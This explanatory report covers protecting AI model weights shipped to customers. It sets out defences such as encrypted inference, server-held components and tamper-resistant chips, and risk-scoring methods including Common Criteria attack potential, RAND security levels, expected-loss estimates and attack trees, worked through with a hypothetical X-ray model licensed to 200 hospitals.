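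Speed is the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues estimated around 2025 that the method makes typical workloads 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A language model that normally answers in 10 seconds would take between 2.8 hours and 11.6 days. Exact versions of the method also work on whole numbers, so the owner has to quantize the model, which can reduce its accuracy. Small models that run once an hour might be practical sooner than chatbots.

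A faster method would still need the owner's help with every answer, so the customer could not work offline. Unless the two sides add further protection, the owner would also see each answer, which a hospital might not allow. If the answers are hidden from the owner, a dishonest customer could send some of the encrypted weights in place of an encrypted answer, and the owner would decrypt them without noticing. The owner therefore has to require proof that the ciphertext came from running the model on a real input, which adds computation.

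Encryption of this kind would address the claims about hidden software and trusted chips well, but it would not stop anyone from training a surrogate model on the decrypted answers.

### Keeping a vital part on the server

An owner can also ship only part of the model. If the customer's machine never holds the final layers or the private database, controlling that machine will not reveal them. Of the three replies, only this one lets many owners run their models at normal speed today.

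Keeping part of the model on the owner's server means that the customer needs a connection and the owner must defend the server. A privileged attacker can also record what the device sends to the server and what comes back, then train a replacement for the missing part alone. Under the learning bound that Cheng and colleagues use, a part with a hundredth of the complexity needs roughly a hundredth of the examples, all else being equal. Keeping only a tiny part on the server therefore saves computing costs but may make that part easy to imitate.

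A private database can be harder to copy. If it contains a million facts that can't be inferred from one another, a thousand answers reveal only a small share. The owner can also change the facts, limit each account's queries, and notice a customer who requests every entry in order. The protection comes from leaving the valuable information out of the shipped product, and it lasts only while the owner's server stays secure.

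### Tamper-resistant chips

A chip that resists physical attack would help most where the owner has to ship everything, as with the weld camera. AMD announced such chips in November 2026, in a press release that TechPowerUp published as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, with sensors that detect physical attacks, to the back of the main one. The chip won't start if somebody damages or removes the protective layer. Other circuits detect voltage glitches, which attackers use to make a processor skip a security check.

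These chips are for embedded devices, and the fastest can perform up to 369 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is ample for a typical image classifier. They also support quantum-resistant signatures. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so the camera's manufacturer can design for them now but cannot yet ship cameras that use them.

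The announcement describes what the chips should do, but outside laboratories have yet to attack them. It covers the chips themselves, while a large model may need separate memory chips, where an interposer could record the traffic. The manufacturer would still have to trust AMD and protect its own signing keys. Even so, forcing an attacker to spend months in a laboratory instead of using a cheap memory attack would be a real gain. The engineer at a rival company might then be able to copy the model only by pointing the camera at welds and recording the model's answers.

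### Worth preventing anyway

Protection that some attacker could still defeat is worth having if it costs less than the losses it avoids. An administrator can defeat encryption, for example, but an owner who skips it for that reason makes theft easy for everyone else.

The same reasoning applies to delay. If $20,000 of obfuscation work keeps a rival from copying the weld camera for four months, and that lead earns the manufacturer $100,000, the work pays for itself even if the rival eventually succeeds. The attacker's budget and the number of copies also matter. A company that supplies one hospital has to consider what that hospital can do, while a company that sells 50,000 cameras has to consider its most capable buyer, who can extract the model once and pass it to everyone else.

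For a few owners, a single leaked copy would bankrupt the company or put dangerous abilities in public hands. Making theft less likely is not enough to justify shipping the weights in these cases.

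## Scoring the risk that remains

Some risk always remains, so an owner has to decide how much to accept and which protection to buy next. Three methods help with different parts of that decision. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, rates how much effort an attack takes. RAND, a research institute, has defined security levels by the attackers a system can keep out. A loss estimate expresses the risk in money, so the owner can compare it with the cost of protection. The ratings, prices and probabilities in the examples are illustrative, and an owner should replace them with its own.

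### Points for effort

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, assigns points to an attack for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
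| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy (under a day) 1, moderate (under a month) 4, difficult (a month or more) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. Limited access can also rule out an attack. For example, if the owner changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting.

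Suppose a rival's engineer buys the weld camera. If the manufacturer has only encrypted the model, a proficient person with standard tools might extract it in an afternoon. That attack scores 3 points, all for expertise. If the manufacturer has also compiled and obfuscated the model, an expert might need six weeks. The attack then scores 13 points, 7 for time and 6 for expertise, which raises its rating from Basic to Enhanced-Basic.

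A score can fall sharply when somebody publishes an attack, even if the server has not changed. Inventing DDRop, the memory attack on confidential computing, might have taken over six months (19), experts in several fields (8) and bespoke equipment (7), for a total of 34. De Meulemeester and colleagues then released the design files. A hospital that wants to attack its own server might now need a month (4), one expert (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 14. This lowers the attack's rating from Beyond High to Moderate.

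ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), an EU version for products such as payment terminals, separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it with a script. On its scale, finding the attack on the obfuscated camera might score 12 and repeating it 9. Evaluators add the two scores, but the manufacturer should also consider the second separately, because it plans to stay ahead by releasing a new model every few months. If the same script extracts each new model in a day, the obfuscation delays only the first theft.

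Attacks that combine several flaws are harder to rate. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, describes an attack on Qualcomm's TEE for phones that used four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 points to find under the smartcard version of the method. Adding those scores would give 24 to 32 points but would count the same expert and tools four times. ENISA's rules avoid this by adding up the time for each step and rating the whole path once. O'Donoghue considers the smartcard method poorly suited to such attacks in general, because it was designed for physical attacks on simple devices.

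The points measure the effort an attack requires, so they do not show whether anyone will try. Common Criteria notes that a probability of attack is difficult to derive from an attacker's motivation, except when the motivation is extremely high or low.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, starts from the attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They then defined five security levels (SLs):

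| Level | Should stop | Independent security layers in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

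RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its benchmark for each lower level lists the measures a system would need at minimum. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with SL4 network security does not have SL4 protection if it leaves an unprotected copy of the weights on a backup disk.

The levels were written for developers of frontier models and work less well for the X-ray company, because many of the measures depend on the owner controlling the building. Guards and a visitor log don't stop a hospital that hosts the server, so the company should treat the hospital as an insider and start its comparison at SL3.

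RAND's levels also don't specify how much protection a model should have. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same approach to research ideas, says its framework describes what an organisation would need to do if it wanted to protect something against a given attacker. The organisation has to decide for itself whether that protection is worth the cost.

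### Putting the risk in money

For that decision, an owner can estimate

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × loss from a success.

If a company expects one serious attempt every two years, each with a 20% chance of success, and a theft would cost it $2 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $2 million = $200,000 a year.

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. RAND gives a similar warning about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation.

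| Method | Measures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | The effort one attack takes | Whether anyone will try, and what a theft would cost |
| RAND's levels | The attackers a whole system should stop | The model's value, and whether protecting it is worth the price |
| Expected loss | The average cost of theft per year | Attacks nobody has thought of, and losses the owner could not survive |

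### Finding the cheapest path

An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into ways of reaching it, and each of those into steps. Here is one for a rival that wants a model good enough to compete with the X-ray company's. The rival needs only one of the four main branches but must complete every step within it.

- Read the weights at a hospital: $65,000
  - Bribe someone who administers the server: $20,000
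  - Buy and fit a memory interposer: $5,000
  - Pay a specialist to extract the weights: $40,000
- Bribe one of the company's employees to copy the master file: $150,000
- Trick the key service into sending the model key: $180,000
  - Steal the key that signs the company's software: $100,000
  - Get altered software onto the approved list: $80,000
- Train a surrogate model: $40,000
  - Collect answers through a hospital's licence: $10,000
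  - Train and test the surrogate: $30,000

The score is the total cost of the cheapest branch, which here is $40,000. The company could spend heavily on tamper-proof servers without raising it. Common Criteria evaluators apply the same logic, so a product that claims to resist High attacks fails if even one attack rated at 21 points succeeds.

The tree depends on who is attacking. A dishonest hospital does not have to bribe its own administrator, so it can read the weights for $45,000. A state hacking group may already have the tools and specialists, and RAND points out that one more attack costs such a group far less than developing the capability. The company should also check whether a surrogate would be good enough to sell. If not, it can remove that branch, and the rival's cheapest path becomes the $65,000 one.

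### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of a stack's layers is a reliable way to estimate its strength only if the layers fail independently. If three such layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a corrupt administrator. That cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats all three layers at once. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails by itself with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is therefore

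0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

This is 50 times the first estimate, even though each layer on its own is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth and fifth layer with the same weakness leaves the risk at about 5%. If the shared cause accounted for a tenth of each layer's failures instead of half, three layers would reduce the risk to about 1.1%.

DDRop shows how such a failure can happen. The X-ray company encrypts the model, releases the key only to approved software and checks the server's attestation. One forged measurement defeats all three protections because they all depend on the same processor to report accurate measurements.

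The owner can find shared causes of failure by listing the people, keys, suppliers and chips that each layer relies on. Anything listed under more than one layer deserves attention. Splitting one administrator's powers between two people costs less than another round of obfuscation and may help more.

### The attacker's calculation

A thief who weighs costs and benefits will attack only if the expected profit is positive:

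profit = s × G − C − d × F.

Here *s* is the chance of success, *G* the value of the model to the thief, *C* the cost of the attack, *d* the chance of being caught and punished, and *F* the penalty, including damages and lost business.

Suppose a rival values the model at $600,000 and has a 50% chance of getting it by the $65,000 path. If the rival also faces a 20% chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected profit is $300,000 − $65,000 − $200,000 = $35,000. If fingerprints and server logs raise the chance of the penalty to 30%, the rival has an expected loss of $65,000. Doubling the cost of the attack instead would give it an expected loss of $30,000.

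An anonymous thief in a country where the company cannot sue faces almost no penalty. For that thief, the same attack has an expected profit of $235,000, and only technical measures or a less valuable model would discourage it. Other people do not weigh profit against penalty. Mistral blamed its leak on an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer, who presumably was not after a profit. Deterrence therefore reduces the number of attempts in the loss formula, but an owner should not assume that it reduces that number to zero.

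The value of a model also falls with age. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Suppose the X-ray model cost $5 million to develop, $2 million for computing and $3 million for labelled scans. If the same trend applied, the cost of rebuilding it after *t* months would be

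$3 million + $2 million × 2^(−t/8).

After two years this comes to $3.25 million. The computing has become much cheaper, but a rival still needs radiologists to label the scans. A model trained mostly on public data would lose its value faster, particularly if someone releases a comparable model for free.

### A model in 200 hospitals

Suppose the X-ray company now licenses its model to 200 hospitals, each with a server in its own data centre and an annual fee of $50,000. The company estimates the risk for the coming year by three routes, with a likely range for each figure:

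| Route | Attempts per year | Chance of success without protection | Loss from a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights at a hospital | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 90% (80 to 100%) | $4m ($2m to $8m) |
| An employee takes the master copy | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 50% (30 to 80%) | $4m ($2m to $8m) |
| A rival trains a surrogate | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.2) | 50% (30 to 80%) | $1m ($0.5m to $2m) |

The figure of 0.2 attempts corresponds to one attempt per year for every 1,000 hospitals. The three routes contribute $720,000, $40,000 and $50,000, so the expected loss without protection is $810,000 a year. The company then adds four layers in turn:

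| Layer added | Effect | Expected annual loss afterwards | Range | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $810,000 | $170,000 to $3.8m | None |
| Encryption, compilation and obfuscation | Success at a hospital falls to 60% (40 to 90%) | $570,000 | $94,000 to $3.5m | $40,000 |
| Confidential computing with key release | Success at a hospital falls to 20% (5 to 50%) | $250,000 | $24,000 to $2.2m | $150,000 |
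| Fingerprints, logs and a negotiated contract | 40% fewer attempts at hospitals (0 to 60%); the company recovers 12% of losses from stolen weights (0 to 25%) | $170,000 | $15,000 to $2.2m | $60,000 |
| Tighter control of the master copy | An employee's chance of success falls to 10% (5 to 40%) | $140,000 | $11,000 to $2.0m | $20,000 |

The 12% for legal recovery is based on an assumed 30% chance of finding a defendant who can pay and an assumed average award, after legal fees, of 40% of the loss. The company counts no recovery for surrogates because courts have not settled whether training one is unlawful. The ranges combine all the favourable inputs at one end and all the unfavourable ones at the other, so the true values are unlikely to be near either end.

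In the central estimate, the four layers cost $270,000 a year and prevent losses of about $670,000. In the favourable case, hardly anyone tries to steal the model, so the layers prevent only about $160,000 in losses, less than they cost. In the unfavourable case, they prevent about $1.7 million but still leave an expected loss of $2 million.

The table overstates the value of measures added early. Obfuscation seems to pay for itself easily, but its benefit was calculated before the company added the protected hardware. Suppose that removing obfuscation from the finished stack would raise the chance of successful copying at a hospital from 20% to only 22%. Obfuscation would then prevent about $8,000 of losses a year. If it accounts for $30,000 of the first layer's cost, the company should drop it and keep the encryption, which key release depends on.

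None of the four layers affects the $50,000 expected loss from surrogates, so its share of the total has grown from 6% to about 35%. The next measure to consider is probably a limit on the number of requests, enforced inside the protected software.

This estimate would no longer hold if someone shared a working attack. Suppose a technician at one hospital works out how to defeat the protection and posts the instructions. If there is a 1% chance that someone at each of the 200 hospitals tries them within the year, and they work 90% of the time, the risk at each hospital is only 0.9%, but the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − 0.009)²⁰⁰, or 84%.

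The company should also repeat the calculation as the model ages. If every loss in the first table halves in the second year, the layers prevent about $330,000 of losses and still cost $270,000. A year later, they might not be worth renewing for that version.

### What AI agents do to the estimates

Estimates of attack costs based on human labour are probably already too high for attacks on software. Li and colleagues decompiled models with the help of GPT-4o. Stronger models and agents have since compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and found weaknesses in mathematical problems used for encryption. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's report on weights, expects AI to give more power to attackers with few resources.

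The rating methods do not yet fully account for AI agents. A GlobalPlatform group is developing ratings for software attacks, and in May 2026 O'Donoghue listed AI agents as a new topic for the group, under the time needed to find and exploit a flaw.

Until better figures exist, an owner could lower the time rating for software attacks by one or two steps in the table and the expertise rating by one. For the obfuscated weld camera, six weeks of work by an expert would become two to four weeks by a proficient person. The score would fall from 13 to between 5 and 7, which puts the attack back in the Basic category. The points for access and equipment should stay the same, because an agent cannot open a locked server or solder a circuit board.

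Cheaper labour can also change which path is cheapest. If an agent cuts the cost of the specialist's work at the hospital from $40,000 to $10,000, reading the weights costs $35,000, which is less than the $40,000 cost of a surrogate. Agents might make surrogates cheaper too, so the company should update every branch of the tree.

The owner can estimate extraction time better with a direct test than with a rule of thumb. Its test team can time an extraction using a current agent, then repeat the test when a much stronger agent comes out. The owner can also use these agents to find and fix flaws before release, which offsets part of what the attacker gains from them.

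### Are the numbers worth anything?

The risk estimate is the product of three guesses, so it is itself a guess. Nobody knows, for example, whether hospitals will make 0.2 attempts a year or 0.02. The formal methods also rely on judgement. Common Criteria states that its point values are "not mathematically proven". RAND describes its feasibility scores as a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about physical attacks, bribery and tampering with supplies, which matter a great deal when the customer has the server.

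The estimate may leave out the most difficult attacks. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, requires evaluators to report remaining weaknesses only one category above the level they tested, because they typically would not recognise harder ones.

The objection is right about the final figure. A remaining risk of $141,520 is too precise to report to a board, and even $140,000 is misleading without its range. But the X-ray company still has to decide whether to buy confidential computing, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. It can also calculate how many attempts would justify the expense. Confidential computing lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20%, which saves 0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million per attempt. At $150,000 a year, it pays for itself if serious attempts occur more often than about once every eleven years across all 200 hospitals combined. The company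 may be unable to estimate the exact rate, but it can probably judge whether the rate is above or below that threshold.

Comparisons between layers are also more reliable than totals. If the company estimates the loss from stolen weights at twice its true value, it overstates the benefit of every layer that protects them by the same factor, and the ranking of those layers stays the same. Misjudging how well a particular layer works, however, can change the ranking, so testing the layers is a better use of money than further debate about the model's value.

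The reply is weakest where a single theft would be a disaster, because an average is of little use there. In those cases, the owner should choose which attacker it must be able to stop and use RAND's levels to see what that requires.

### Accepting, insuring, reducing or avoiding the risk

An owner can accept the remaining risk if it could survive the largest loss in the estimated range and the next layer of protection would cost more than it saves. The case for accepting the risk is stronger if even the cheapest attack would cost more than the model is worth, but this is not sufficient on its own because some attackers have motives other than profit. A named manager should sign a dated record of the decision and the assumptions behind it.

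Insurance suits a loss that is unlikely but too large to absorb. With all four layers in place, the X-ray company has about a 2.6% chance per year of losing its weights. A policy that paid $3 million for that loss would pay out $78,000 a year on average. The company might still reasonably pay an annual premium of $120,000 if it could not otherwise survive the loss. It should check the wording first, since cyber policies often cover investigations and legal claims but not the lost value of a trade secret.

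A new layer is worth adding if it saves more than it costs, counting only savings beyond what the existing layers already provide. The owner should start with the path in the attack tree that is cheapest for the attacker, or with a cause of failure that several layers share.

An owner can avoid the risk by keeping the weights in-house, as RAND recommends. It can do this for the customers it trusts least and still ship the weights to the others.

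A score needs an expiry date, because attacks improve even when the product stays the same. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) asks evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed since their last search when they finish their report. A model owner could run the same search monthly and recalculate the full score once a year. Some events call for a new score at once:

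- Someone publishes an attack on a processor, compiler or protection tool that the product uses, especially with working code or design files.
- A supplier withdraws a certificate or announces a flaw that it cannot fix.
- A signing key, an administrator's account or a customer's copy may have leaked.
- A new AI agent clearly outperforms the one the owner used in its last test.
- The owner releases a new model, adds a new type of customer or greatly increases the number of sites.
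- A rival releases a comparable model, which may lower the value of the owner's and justify spending less.
- A court decides whether a contract term or legal claim that the owner relies on is enforceable.
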